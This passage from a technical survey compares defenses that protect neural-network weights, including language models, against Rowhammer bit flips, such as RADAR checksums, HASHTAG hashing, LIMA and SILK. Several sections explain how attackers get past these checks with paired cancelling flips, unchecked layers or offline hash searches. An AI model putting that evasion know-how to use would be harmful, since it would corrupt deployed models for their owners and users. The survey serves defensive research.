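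This design has also only been simulated. In 10,000 simulated swaps, none failed when all components matched their specification, 0.14% failed when components varied by up to 10%, and 9.6% failed when they varied by up to 20%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even with a 10% failure rate, the defense would hold for more than 500 days at a threshold of 1,000 activations.

The user decides which data to protect, so DRAM-Locker doesn't need a ranking of bits, but it does depend on knowing which rows are neighbors. Intel's Cojocar and Leong (2026) explain in *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?* that a memory controller often lacks this information because chips scramble the order of their rows internally and replace defective rows with spares. Locking the row with the next address may therefore leave the real neighbor unlocked. Abumandour and colleagues point out that defenses built around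 adjacent rows fail when an attacker hammers from two rows away. DRAM-Locker could lock those rows too, but this would require a longer table and more swaps.

### HammerDodger

Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *HammerDodger*, move the weights in software, which works on existing machines and needs no retraining. They use the fact that the order of the channels inside a network is arbitrary. For two layers with weight matrices W1 and W2 and a function f that treats each channel separately,

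W2 · f(W1 · x) = (W2 · Pᵀ) · f(P · W1 · x)

where P is any reordering of the channels. The outputs stay the same, but most weights now sit at different addresses. An attacker who has prepared a flip for one critical weight will probably hit a less important one.

Gongye and colleagues recommend reordering the channels once per second, because an attacker needs dozens of seconds to prepare the memory. On a workstation processor, each reordering of ResNet-18 took 14 milliseconds, which slowed the network from 86.3 to 85.1 images per second. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, reordering a 7-billion-parameter model would take more than eight seconds, too long to repeat every second.

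For each of three networks, HammerDodger found 20 different sets of bit flips that reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, then applied them to thousands of reordered versions of the network. Average accuracy stayed high, but some versions did badly. HammerDodger therefore also runs 20 reference images through the network, one at a time, and reloads the model from disk when the outputs have drifted too far on average. With a strict limit on this drift, all three networks kept almost all their accuracy. The reloads slowed the ResNet-18 by less than 10% and the smaller networks by more.

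The reloads are essential because reordering moves a damaged weight without repairing it and puts another weight on the weak cell. An attacker who keeps hammering that cell could damage one weight after another. A targeted attack might also avoid triggering a reload if it barely changes the outputs for the 20 reference pictures.

### General-purpose protections

Protecting every row removes the need to guess which bits the attacker wants to flip. Abumandour and colleagues acknowledge that defenses that count row activations would stop their attack, as they would any other Rowhammer attack between programs.

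In refresh management, part of the DDR5 standard, the controller periodically sends a command that gives the chip extra time to refresh rows it identifies as at risk of bit flips. Cojocar and Leong warn that the chip may lack the resources to identify these rows, the weakness that also undermined target row refresh. In a variant called directed refresh management, the controller specifies a heavily used row and the chip refreshes the rows physically next to it, so the controller doesn't need the chip's row layout.

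Microsoft uses directed refresh in Sigries, a defense built into its Azure Cobalt 200 server processor and described in *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026). Small tables count the most active rows in each section of memory. If an access pattern overflows a table, the controller instead refreshes the neighbors of each activated row with a fixed probability. With a probability of 1 in 150 and a threshold of 3,000 activations on each side of the victim row, the chance that an attacker reaches the threshold without triggering a refresh is (149/150)^6000, or about 4 × 10^−18.

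The weak point is the switch back, when the tables restart at zero even though a row may already have received hundreds of activations since its neighbors' last refresh. By rotating among sections, an attacker could cause a failure in about one second, compared with 13 years if the controller relied on chance alone. Taneja and Qureshi calculated this result without attacking a real machine, and they had to estimate Sigries' settings because Microsoft has not published them.

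Per-row activation counting stores a counter in every row instead of using small tables. When a counter gets too high, the chip sends a back-off signal that makes the controller stop serving requests and issue refresh management commands. The refreshes therefore happen only when needed, according to *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions to DRAM Read Disturbance* (2024). The drawback is that the chip has to update a counter at every activation. Woo and colleagues cite simulations with an average slowdown of about 10%. Kim and colleagues (2025) instead changed the memory timings on real processors and measured slowdowns of 1.06% on average and 3.28% at most on standard processor benchmarks. The real-machine figures deserve more weight, but they don't establish the slowdown for graphics cards. Google expects support for per-row counting in upcoming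 DDR5 memory and its low-power relative LPDDR6.

An operating system can also isolate tenants by placing their data in separate regions of memory, so that no tenant's rows are next to another's. Siloz and Citadel do this for CPUs. *GPUBreach* suggests that such methods could protect graphics cards if Nvidia supported them in its driver. Isolation wouldn't help against an attacker who can hammer rows in the same region as the weights.

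Memory integrity checking detects bit flips but doesn't prevent them. The controller uses a secret key to compute a short code for each block of data, stores it with the block and checks it at every read. With a 64-bit code, a block altered by an attacker without the key has about a 1 in 2^64 chance of passing the check, no matter how many bits were flipped. The check can't restore the weights, so an attacker could still interrupt the service. Intel has a related proprietary feature, cryptographic ECC, which transforms the data with a secret key and can still correct errors.

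Encryption is not enough without integrity checking, and Google does not consider it a valuable defense on its own. It could even make bit flips more harmful to neural networks, because one flipped bit in the encrypted data scrambles a whole block, commonly 16 bytes, when the controller decrypts it. In a BF16 model, a 16-byte block holds eight weights, and there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of them has its top exponent bit set after scrambling.

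### What is available, and whom to trust

| Protection | Status in 2026 | Tests on graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| DNN-Defender, DRAM-Locker | simulation only | none |
| HammerDodger | research software | accuracy with simulated flips |
| Refresh management | in the DDR5 standard and some GDDR6X chips | slowdown under abuse |
| Sigries | in use in Azure Cobalt 200 | none |
| Per-row activation counting | optional in DDR5, not yet in systems | none |
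| Tenant isolation | research software for processors | none |
| Integrity checking | Intel's cryptographic ECC; other designs in research | none |

There is little evidence about these defenses on graphics cards. Lin and colleagues, who recommend several of these hardware defenses against GPUThor, note that their effects on speed, bandwidth and storage use on such cards remain unexplored. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied refresh management on graphics cards in *Not so Refreshing* and found a new way to attack the cards. Memory stops serving requests during the extra refreshes, and they slowed other applications by a factor of more than 4.8 on average by triggering these refreshes on purpose.

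Most of these protections require the model's owner to trust hardware that somebody else controls. DNN-Defender needs a list of the sensitive rows, and the operating system would have to update it whenever the model moves in memory. In a cloud, both the operating system and the controller usually belong to the provider. DRAM-Locker explicitly assumes a trustworthy operating system, since an attacker who took it over could unlock the rows. The controller depends on the memory chip to refresh the right rows, and Cojocar and Leong consider protections inside the chip difficult to check from outside, although per-row activation counting has an optional test mode for its counters. Integrity checking requires the least trust in the chip, because the controller can detect a wrong block whatever caused it, but the owner still has to trust the controller with the key.

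## RADAR: checksums over groups of weights

The program that runs a neural network can also check the weights itself, without help from the memory controller. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) does this with checksums. The program divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and stores two bits of the sum as a signature. If a group's signature later changes, the program sets the whole group to zero and keeps running.

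Li and colleagues tailored the signature to progressive bit search. They ran this attack 100 times on each of two image classifiers with 8-bit weights, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips on ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 on ResNet-18 hit the most significant bit of a weight. Most of the targeted weights had been small, with stored values between −32 and 32, and flipping the top bit turned them into some of the largest in the layer. A low-overhead check for top-bit flips would therefore catch nearly all of this attack's flips.

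### How the signature works

The owner calculates the reference signatures by applying steps 1 to 4 to a clean copy of the model. While the model runs, the program repeats these steps for every group of weights it loads from main memory, then performs steps 5 and 6.

1. **Interleaving.** The program forms each group from weights that are some distance apart in the layer. With 128 weights and a distance of 8, the first group consists of weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120.
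2. **Masking.** A secret 16-bit key for each layer decides which weights count with their sign reversed. A 1 in the key leaves the sign alone, and a 0 reverses it. The mask affects only the sum, not the weights that the network uses.
3. **Summing.** The program adds up the masked weights of the group to get the sum M.
4. **Shortening.** It keeps two digits of the sum:

   S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

   S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

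The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one.
5. **Comparison.** The program compares the two digits with the reference signature, which it keeps in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer can't alter it.
6. **Recovery.** If the digits don't match the signature, the program sets every weight in the group to zero before the network uses them.

Flipping the top bit of a weight changes the sum M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which leaves S_B as it was but changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions leave M unchanged, so RADAR does not detect them.

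### Two flips that cancel out

Without the mask, a group of four weights, 85, −20, 12 and −7, has a sum of 70, so its signature is 00. If an attacker flips the top bit of the first weight, 85 becomes −43 and the sum drops by 128 to −58. Both −58/256 and −58/128 round down to −1, which is odd, so the signature becomes 11 and the program detects the flip.

Now the attacker also flips the top bit of the second weight, which turns −20 into 108. The sum rises by 128, back to 70, so the signature is 00 again and the group passes the check even though two of its four weights are badly wrong.

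The mask can prevent this. Suppose the key for these four weights is 1011, which reverses the sign of the second weight. Flipping that weight's top bit now lowers the sum instead of raising it, and the two changes add up to −256.

| Weights | Plain sum | Signature | Sum with key 1011 | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85, −20, 12, −7 | 70 | 00 | 110 | 00 |
| −43, −20, 12, −7 | −58 | 11 | −18 | 11 |
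| −43, 108, 12, −7 | 70 | 00 | −146 | 10 |

With a different key, such as 1101, the first two weights would keep their signs and the flips would cancel out as before. A random key gives two weights opposite signs half the time, so an attacker who doesn't know the key has an even chance of being caught with each pair of flips. The mask keeps the attacker from knowing which pairs will cancel out, but it doesn't make cancellation rarer overall. Two flips from 0 to 1, which a plain sum would always reveal, now cancel out half the time.

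A 50% chance of detecting each pair is good enough for raising an alarm. If an attacker adds a partner to each of ten damaging flips, and the pairs are independent of one another, the chance that all ten escape detection is about 1 in 1,000. The same odds are much less adequate for keeping the model accurate, because about five of the damaging flips would get through. In Li and colleagues' tests, five flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.79% to 5.66%.

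The mask also gets weaker in large groups. A 16-bit key has to repeat within a group of 512 weights. If it starts again after every 16 weights, as the published pseudocode suggests, weights 16 places apart in the group are always masked the same way. An attacker who knew the grouping but not the key could flip the top bits of two such weights in opposite directions, and the changes would always cancel out in the checksum.

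If both the key and the grouping leak, the attacker can calculate every sum in advance. They can then pair each damaging flip with a second flip in the same group that keeps the signature unchanged, so the program raises no alarm. This doubles the number of flips, and each second flip needs a memory cell that the attacker can flip in the right direction, but a large group offers hundreds of candidates. The reference signatures must also stay secret, because there are only 65,536 possible keys, and someone who knows the weights, the grouping and a few dozen signatures could try every key to find the one that fits. An owner who suspects a leak can draw new keys, change the grouping and recalculate the signatures from a clean copy of the weights.

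### Why interleaving helps

Progressive bit search often picks several weights that are close together. If a group consists of neighboring weights, it may contain two or more flips, which the signature can miss. Interleaving puts neighboring weights in different groups, so most damaged groups contain exactly one flip. The signature always detects a single flip in the top bit.

On ResNet-20 with groups of 64 neighboring weights, RADAR detected only about seven out of ten flips. Interleaving improved detection. On ResNet-18 with interleaving, RADAR detected about 9.5 out of ten flips, even in large groups.

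The flips RADAR still missed on ResNet-18 may mostly have been in lower bits. Of the 1,000 flips there, 87 did not hit the top bit. If all 87 hit the next bit down, the signature would catch about half of them and miss roughly 4% of all flips. Li and colleagues report a detection rate of 96.1%, which means 3.9% were missed.

Interleaving also makes it harder for an attacker to cancel out one flip with another in the same group. Li and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 with an attacker who knew about the checksum but not the key or the grouping. Each attack made ten flips plus ten more in the opposite direction, meant to cancel out the first ten. Detection fell sharply when the groups consisted of neighboring weights, but with interleaving it stayed close to the level for an ordinary attack. The test supports interleaving only as long as the grouping stays secret, and a single distance per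 layer is easy to guess. Li and colleagues used the group size as the distance and added a fixed offset of 3 in all their experiments.

A random permutation hides the grouping much better. *SANAI* uses one, chosen by a secret key, to decide which weights share a block of an error-correcting code. When blocks consisted of neighboring weights, 500 flips by progressive bit search left 9 to 49 blocks with more flips than the code could correct. With the permutation, there were no such blocks in five of six settings, and the worst-hit blocks contained two or three flips, which SANAI's code can correct. RADAR's two-digit signature, however, would miss about half of the groups with two top-bit flips, so a better permutation would help RADAR only when there are far fewer flips than groups.

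### Setting a damaged group to zero

RADAR can't identify which weight in a group has changed and doesn't store the original values, so it sets the whole group to zero. Li and colleagues considered stopping the system to download a clean copy or handing over to a backup, but both take time, whereas zeroing is immediate.

Zeroing a group often works because most weights are close to zero. Suppose a weight of 10 has become −118. Replacing it with 0 reduces the error from 128 steps to 10. The other weights in the group are lost too, but these are mostly small, and the zeroed groups are a tiny part of the network. Ten groups of 512 contain 5,120 of ResNet-18's nearly 12 million weights. Interleaving also spreads the lost weights across the layer, which probably does less harm than wiping out a whole stretch of one filter.

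The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-20 on small images and ResNet-18 on ImageNet after ten bit flips, once RADAR had zeroed the groups of weights it flagged.

| Model | Clean | Attacked | Group size | Recovered, neighboring weights | Recovered, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 8 | 80.86% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 16 | 70.53% | 77.96% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 32 | 61.62% | 61.32% |
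| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 128 | 62.69% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 256 | 59.95% | 64.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 512 | 57.46% | 60.69% |

The paper's abstract reports a recovered accuracy above 69% for ResNet-18, but none of these results reach it. Still, a loss of 3 to 9 points on ResNet-18 is much better than a useless model. ResNet-20 loses more. With groups of 32, ten flips lead RADAR to remove at most 320 weights, about 0.1% of the network, yet accuracy ends up almost 29 points below normal. The attack targets sensitive places, so removing the weights that share a group with a flipped one can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

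Zeroing is therefore best used as a stopgap. An owner with a clean copy on disk can use the alarm to find the damaged groups and reload only those, which restores the weights exactly.

### Storage and running time

Li and colleagues used a simulated eight-core Arm processor to compare RADAR with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard checksum for detecting errors in stored or transmitted data. The CRC versions they chose detect any two flips in a group, whatever their direction. The times are for one image, and RADAR's include interleaving.

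| Model and group size | Check | Storage | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8 | RADAR | 8.2 KB | 3.5 ms (5.3%) |
| ResNet-20, 8 | CRC | 28.7 KB | 17.9 ms (27%) |
| ResNet-18, 512 | RADAR | 5.6 KB | 60 ms (1.8%) |
| ResNet-18, 512 | CRC | 36.4 KB | 317 ms (9.7%) |

RADAR is about five times as fast as the CRC, but in exchange it misses pairs of flips that cancel out. An informed attacker would need at least three matching flips in a group to get past the CRC. For a small model on a processor with time to spare, the CRC may be the better choice.

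The signatures have to be small because they need protected memory. *DeepNcode* (2024), which describes a competing defense, calls it a strong assumption that the attacker can't flip the stored signatures. An attacker who could flip them could use RADAR to damage the model, since each flipped signature bit would make RADAR erase a healthy group of weights.

### Flips in lower bits

An attacker can avoid the top bits. Flipping the next bit down changes the sum by 64, and the signature changes only if the sum crosses a multiple of 128. If the sum is equally likely to be anywhere between two multiples, this happens half the time. The chance halves with each lower bit, to 25% for the bit worth 32 and under 1% for the lowest.

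These flips also do less damage. Li and colleagues found that an attacker limited to the second-highest bits of ResNet-20's weights needs around 30 flips to match the damage of ten top-bit flips. An attacker who can't calculate the sums has about a one-in-a-billion chance of making 30 such flips without changing any signature. But an attacker who knows the key and the grouping can choose flips that don't cross a boundary.

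To counter this attack, Li and colleagues propose a third digit, which is 0 or 1 depending on whether ⌊M / 64⌋ is even or odd. It catches any single flip in the second-highest bit and half of those in the bit below. It also increases storage by half, to about 8.4 kilobytes for ResNet-18. They don't use the third digit by default, because they think the extra flips are enough of an obstacle for the attacker.

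That reasoning is weaker for targeted attacks, which don't have to wreck the model. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes an attack that flipped ten bits in ResNet-20 so that the model nearly always assigned images containing a certain pattern to the attacker's chosen class. The paper argues that such an attack could bypass RADAR by leaving the top bits alone, but doesn't test this. It also estimates that protecting all eight bits of each weight in ResNet-20 would raise RADAR's added running time to 40.11%.

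This estimate assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of protected bits, which seems too pessimistic. RADAR already adds up whole weights, so keeping more bits of the sum would take little extra time. Keeping nine bits per group instead of two would catch a single flip in any bit. The signatures for ResNet-18 would grow from 5.6 to about 25 kilobytes, still less than the CRC needs. Pairs of flips that cancel out would remain undetected, because they don't change the sum. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) make the same objection to checksums in *HASHTAG* and use a hash function instead.

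### A retest on graph networks

*Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) tested RADAR on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules as points joined by links. RADAR used groups of 16 weights and two-digit signatures, and the attacks made between 5 and 55 flips in networks trained for six chemical prediction tasks. RADAR detected at least one flip in every attack.

Against progressive bit search, RADAR caught between 69% and 99% of the individual flips, depending on the task, and the networks recovered to within 0.02 of their original scores. They recovered less well from an attack designed for graph networks. In predicting which molecules inhibit HIV, this attack reduced the average score from 0.71 to 0.53, where random guessing scores 0.5. RADAR caught 85% of the flips but raised the score only to 0.58. Kummer and colleagues point out that zeroing also harms weights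 the attacker never touched, and that this harm grows with the number of flips.

### The 2026 retest on language models

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen compared their defense, which rotates the data inside a language model, with several others, including RADAR with groups of 512 weights. The attacker could flip bits only in the 8-bit weights of the models' linear layers, not in the signatures or keys. Liu and Chen measured damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, and counted anything above 100 as a failure.

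In one test, Liu and Chen assumed an attacker who knows everything about the defense, including its settings. They took three bit flips, each enough to ruin an unprotected model, and worked out how to do the same damage to a model protected by RADAR. In each case the attacker needed only one more flip in the same group, chosen to keep the checksum unchanged.

| Model | Clean perplexity | One flip, no defense | Two flips, RADAR |
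|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 2,470 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 429,000 |

This result shows the cancellation example on a real model. RADAR adds almost no protection against an attacker who has obtained the key and the grouping. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' own test, because they explicitly assumed that the attacker doesn't know either.

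Liu and Chen also ran progressive bit search against eight language models, without telling the attacker how the defense was set up. Unprotected models failed after 2 to 18 flips. RADAR delayed failure on several models, but all eight still exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 100 flips. Extra flips sometimes improved a protected model, probably because another flip in a group can change whether RADAR detects the damage and zeroes the group. This experiment is stronger evidence against RADAR than the paired flips, because the attacker needed no secrets. However, flipping 100 precisely chosen bits in real memory is hard.

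In another test, Liu and Chen flipped each bit at random with a probability of 3 in 10,000. RADAR failed in all 1,000 trials on each of four models, whereas the unprotected models failed in only 0.1% to 3.4% of trials. At this rate, a group of 512 weights contains 1.2 flips on average. By the rules above for top and lower bits, the signatures of about a quarter of the groups would change, so RADAR would erase about a quarter of the model. The flips changed only 0.24% of the weights, and most of those changes were harmless.

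Liu and Chen caution that this result describes how RADAR performs under dense random errors, not its general ability to detect flips. The caution is justified, because the test flipped between 860,000 and 15.7 million bits per model, and the error rate was about seven times what Lin and colleagues reached with GPUThor on the most vulnerable graphics card. The result still reveals a flaw in the recovery step, which keeps zeroing groups no matter how many it has already zeroed. A better design would stop and reload the model once the number of damaged groups passed some limit.

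Liu and Chen also measured how much storage and time the checks take on an H200, a recent Nvidia server card. The signatures added 0.049% to the storage, or about 3 megabytes for Qwen2.5-7B. Reading a prompt took 2.2% to 4.9% longer. Generating text took 123% longer on Qwen2.5-7B and 131% longer on the larger Mistral-Nemo, though OPT-125M showed no slowdown. When a model reads a prompt, it uses each weight for many tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so one check covers them all. When it generates text, it goes through all the weights again for every token, and each check takes as long as the one for the whole prompt. These measurements are for Liu and Chen's own software version of RADAR, and a version built into the card's matrix multiplication might be faster.

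## HASHTAG: hashing the most sensitive layers

RADAR's checksums miss pairs of flips that cancel out. HASHTAG, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar published in 2021, replaces the sum with a hash, which most such pairs change. While the network runs, HASHTAG computes an 8-bit hash of each layer it checks and compares it with a reference signature. To save time, it checks only the layers that an attacker is most likely to target. In ResNet-18, checking two of the 21 layers was enough to detect every attack in the tests.

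### Choosing the layers

The owner ranks the layers before deploying the model. The ranking estimates how much the loss would change if a weight w changed its sign. This moves the weight by 2w, so the loss changes by approximately 2w times its gradient g. Squaring this and dropping the constant gives

sensitivity = (w × g)²

One run of backpropagation gives g for every weight. A layer's score is the average sensitivity of its five most sensitive weights, because progressive bit search hit the same layer at most about five times per attack on average.

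The formula is only a rough guide to what an attacker would choose. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps whatever its value, but changing the sign of a stored 5 moves it by only 10. The formula therefore underrates small weights, which progressive bit search mostly targeted in the RADAR tests. The formula still worked for ranking whole layers: in 50 attacks on ResNet-20, most flips hit layers 1 and 7, which had the highest scores.

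### How the hash works

HASHTAG uses the Pearson hash, which relies on a table T that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from 0, the program takes each weight x in turn and updates the hash h:

new h = T(h XOR x)

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. A toy version with 2-bit weights needs a table of only four entries, for example T(0) = 2, T(1) = 0, T(2) = 3 and T(3) = 1.

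| Weights | h after first weight | h after second weight | Final hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, an attacker has flipped the top bit of the first weight, and the hash changes. HASHTAG always detects a change to a single weight, because the table never maps two different values to the same one, so the final hashes also differ. In the third row, a second flip has restored the original hash. With 8-bit hashes, Javaheripi and Koushanfar put the chance of such a collision at 1 in 256 when an attacker changes two or more weights without knowing the secrets.

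The secrets are the table and the order in which the program reads the weights. An attacker who obtained both could easily find collisions. After one damaging flip, the hash of the altered weights differs from the original hash in some pattern of bits at every later weight. About 3% of these patterns (8 of 255) consist of a single bit, and flipping that bit of the next weight restores the hash. ResNet-20's largest layer has 36,864 weights, so after a flip in the middle of it, there are roughly 580 later weights where a second flip would restore the hash. At about 70 of them, the second flip changes only the lowest bit, which does almost no further damage.

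### Detection and overhead

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked each of six 8-bit image classifiers 50 times with progressive bit search. They measured the overhead on a Jetson TX2, a small embedded board, where the CPU computed the hashes while the GPU ran the network.

| Model | Average flips per attack | Layers checked | Inference on graphics chip | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90 | 1 of 11 | 110.7 ms | 0.1 ms |
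| ResNet-20 | 18 | 2 of 20 | 59.4 ms | 0.1 ms |
| AlexNet | 25 | 1 of 8 | 240.7 ms | 1.3 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 2 of 21 | 198.5 ms | 0.7 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 9 | 3 of 37 | 229.7 ms | 1.8 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 5 of 53 | 182.2 ms | 0.1 ms |

HASHTAG detected every attack and raised no false alarms. However, the table shows the smallest number of layers that achieved 100% detection on these same attacks, whereas an owner would have to choose the number in advance. With three layers instead of five, detection on MobileNetV2 was 96.2%. Detecting every attack in 50 runs is also statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The absence of false alarms is more certain, because the hash can't change unless the weights do.

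The paper also reports that HASHTAG runs 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR. This figure compares each check's share of the total running time. ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds to run on the processor used for HASHTAG, which makes HASHTAG's share smaller. The checks themselves took about 2 milliseconds for HASHTAG and 60 for RADAR, on different processors. RADAR also checked every layer, while HASHTAG checked seven.

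### Weight encoding and LIMA

An earlier defense also checked only some layers. *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (Liu, Wen and Wang, 2020) encodes only the sensitive weights, because progressive bit search tends to concentrate its flips in a few layers. The defense multiplies these weights by a matrix and condenses the results into a short code. Unlike a hash, the code is meant to react to attacks but not to harmless random errors. In Javaheripi and Koushanfar's comparison, this method detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 with 12% false alarms, and all attacks on ResNet-34 with 4% false alarms.

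*Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, by Hosseini, Liu and colleagues, describes a method that checks every layer without a stored reference. The owner divides the weights into groups and changes a few of them by 1, until the top two bits of each group's 8-bit sum match the bottom two. For example, the group 85, −20, 12, −7 has a sum of 70, or 01000110, which doesn't match. Lowering the 12 to 11 gives 69, or 01000101, which starts and ends with 01. If an attacker then flips the top bit of the 85, the sum becomes 11000101 and no longer matches.

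Between two runs of the network, the program feeds each layer an artificial input of ones and zeros, so that the layer's ordinary arithmetic adds up the right weights. Hosseini and colleagues ran 20 attacks per setting on three image classifiers. LIMA detected every attack and between 70.5% and 99.5% of the individual flips. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.42 points. Hosseini and colleagues don't report how long a check takes.

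Like other sums, LIMA can miss bit flips that cancel out. Two top-bit flips in the same group always do, even in the same direction, because an 8-bit sum starts again from zero at 256. An attacker who has the weights can work out the grouping, although Hosseini and colleagues expect it to be hard to guess. Under their scheme, a layer of 36,864 weights in groups of nine allows about 330,000 groupings, and a computer can try them all quickly. Checking a dozen groups is enough to rule out a wrong grouping, because only about a quarter of its groups would match by chance.

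### Flips in unchecked layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers HASHTAG checks. But they test only ordinary progressive bit search, which isn't designed to avoid those layers.

In the closest available test, Hosseini and colleagues let an attacker avoid the ResNet-18 layers protected by the 2020 weight encoding. They limited the attacker to one or two flips per page of memory, typically 4 kilobytes, because precise Rowhammer attacks are difficult.

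| Protected layers | Flips needed, one per page | Flips needed, two per page | Undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.6 | 14.2 | – |
| one | 22.8 | 14.5 | 100% |
| two | 23.0 | 14.6 | 100% |

Avoiding two layers required less than one extra flip on average. HASHTAG also used two layers for ResNet-18, and a better hash makes no difference if the attacker doesn't change the hashed weights. The same evasion would therefore very likely work against HASHTAG, although Hosseini and colleagues didn't test that. Keeping the choice of layers secret would help little, since the ranking is public and an attacker with the model can compute it.

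Hosseini and colleagues also tested LIMA against attackers who knew its grouping and tried to evade it with paired flips. No attack succeeded when limited to one flip per page, partly because the two flips in a pair usually have to be close together. With two flips per page and large groups, attackers escaped detection every time, using about 105 or 250 flips depending on the kind of pair. LIMA therefore made evasion much harder than the encoding of selected layers did.

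Some attacks avoid the checked layers without being designed to. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) presents B3FA, which chooses weights by their size instead of their gradient, and argues that HASHTAG's ranking would point to the wrong layers. Abumandour and colleagues make a similar argument for their attack on biases and normalization weights. Neither paper tested its attack against HASHTAG. *Don't Knock!* objects that its backdoor attack can spread flips over all layers, and raises the same objection to weight encoding. But one flip in a checked layer raises HASHTAG's alarm, so spreading the flips wouldn't be enough unless the attacker also avoided those layers.

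### Fast hashes and keyed codes

Checking every layer removes this way around the defense, but the attacker may still look for collisions. In *ModelShield*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2021) hash all the weights on the graphics card after each run and release the answer only if the hashes match. They timed the processing of one image on a GTX 1080 Ti, an older consumer card, with two hash functions. One was SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash designed to make collisions infeasible to find. The other was xxHash, which is much faster but isn't designed to resist a deliberate search for collisions.

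| Model | Inference | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 ms | 74.29 ms | 12.52 ms | 0.19 ms |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms | 22.12 ms | 0.37 ms |

The tree accounts for much of the gain. A hash has to process its input in order, which wastes a graphics card's capacity for parallel work. ModelShield therefore cuts a layer of n blocks into c chunks, hashes them in parallel, then hashes the results. This takes (n/c − 1) + (c − 1) steps, which is lowest when c = √n. VGG-11's largest layer contains 36,864 blocks of 64 bytes, SHA-256's block size. With 192 chunks, the number of steps falls from 36,863 to 382. Guo and colleagues didn't report results for SHA-256 with a tree. If the tree sped up SHA-256 about 60-fold, as it did xxHash, the check on VGG-11 would take around 3 milliseconds, or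 13% of the inference time.

ModelShield uses no key and stores its reference hashes in ordinary memory. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker can't rewrite a hash to match the damaged weights, because the cells in a memory row can flip in only one direction. But the attacker can leave the stored hash alone and look for a damaging set of flips that produces the same hash. Because the hash is unkeyed, anyone who has the weights can run this search on their own computer. A brute-force search for a match with the 64-bit xxHash would take about 2^64 attempts, but xxHash wasn't designed to resist attackers and may allow shortcuts.

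A keyed code prevents this offline search, because an attacker without the key can't calculate the code of the altered weights. One simple version multiplies each weight by its own secret random number and adds up the products modulo a large prime p. If the attacker doesn't know the secret numbers, any set of changes has a 1 in p chance of leaving the sum the same, or about 1 in 2 × 10^18 for a prime near 2^61. RADAR's mask is similar, but its only multipliers are 1 and −1, which is why half the pairs of top-bit flips go undetected.

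### The cost of checking everything

For a large language model, reading the weights takes most of the time. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights occupies 7 gigabytes. A card that reads 4.8 terabytes per second, such as the H200, needs at least

7 GB / 4.8 TB/s ≈ 1.5 ms

to scan it once. Generating one token for a single user also requires one such scan, so a separate check for each token roughly doubles the memory traffic, in line with Liu and Chen's measurements of RADAR.

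Checking less often reduces the cost quickly:

| Full check | Extra memory traffic | Time from one check to the next |
|---|---|---|
| every token | 100% | 2.9 ms |
| every 10 tokens | 10% | 16 ms |
| every 100 tokens | 1% | 147 ms |

These figures assume that the card calculates the code as fast as it reads the weights. ModelShield was much slower, hashing VGG-11's 9.2 million weights in 0.37 milliseconds, or about 25 gigabytes per second. At that rate, hashing a 7-gigabyte model would take 0.28 seconds. A newer card and a larger model should allow a higher speed, but nobody has shown that a cryptographic hash can run as fast as the card reads memory. A server that answers many users at once reads each weight once for all of them, so the time spent on the check is divided among them.

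The better solution is to check the weights as they are used. In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a circuit that authenticates a language model's weights as they arrive from memory. The owner hides a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of every 256-byte block of 4-bit weights, and adds a 128-bit code for every 8 kilobytes. The chip starts calculating with a block once the following block has passed its check, but holds back the results until it has verified the 128-bit code.

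In simulation, SILK added 0.41% to the time needed to read the weights of a small language model, compared with 1.95% for a design that stores all its codes separately. It raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. But SILK requires a purpose-built chip. On an existing graphics card, the owner could try to add a keyed sum to the program that multiplies the matrices, since that program already loads every weight.

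### The gap between check and use

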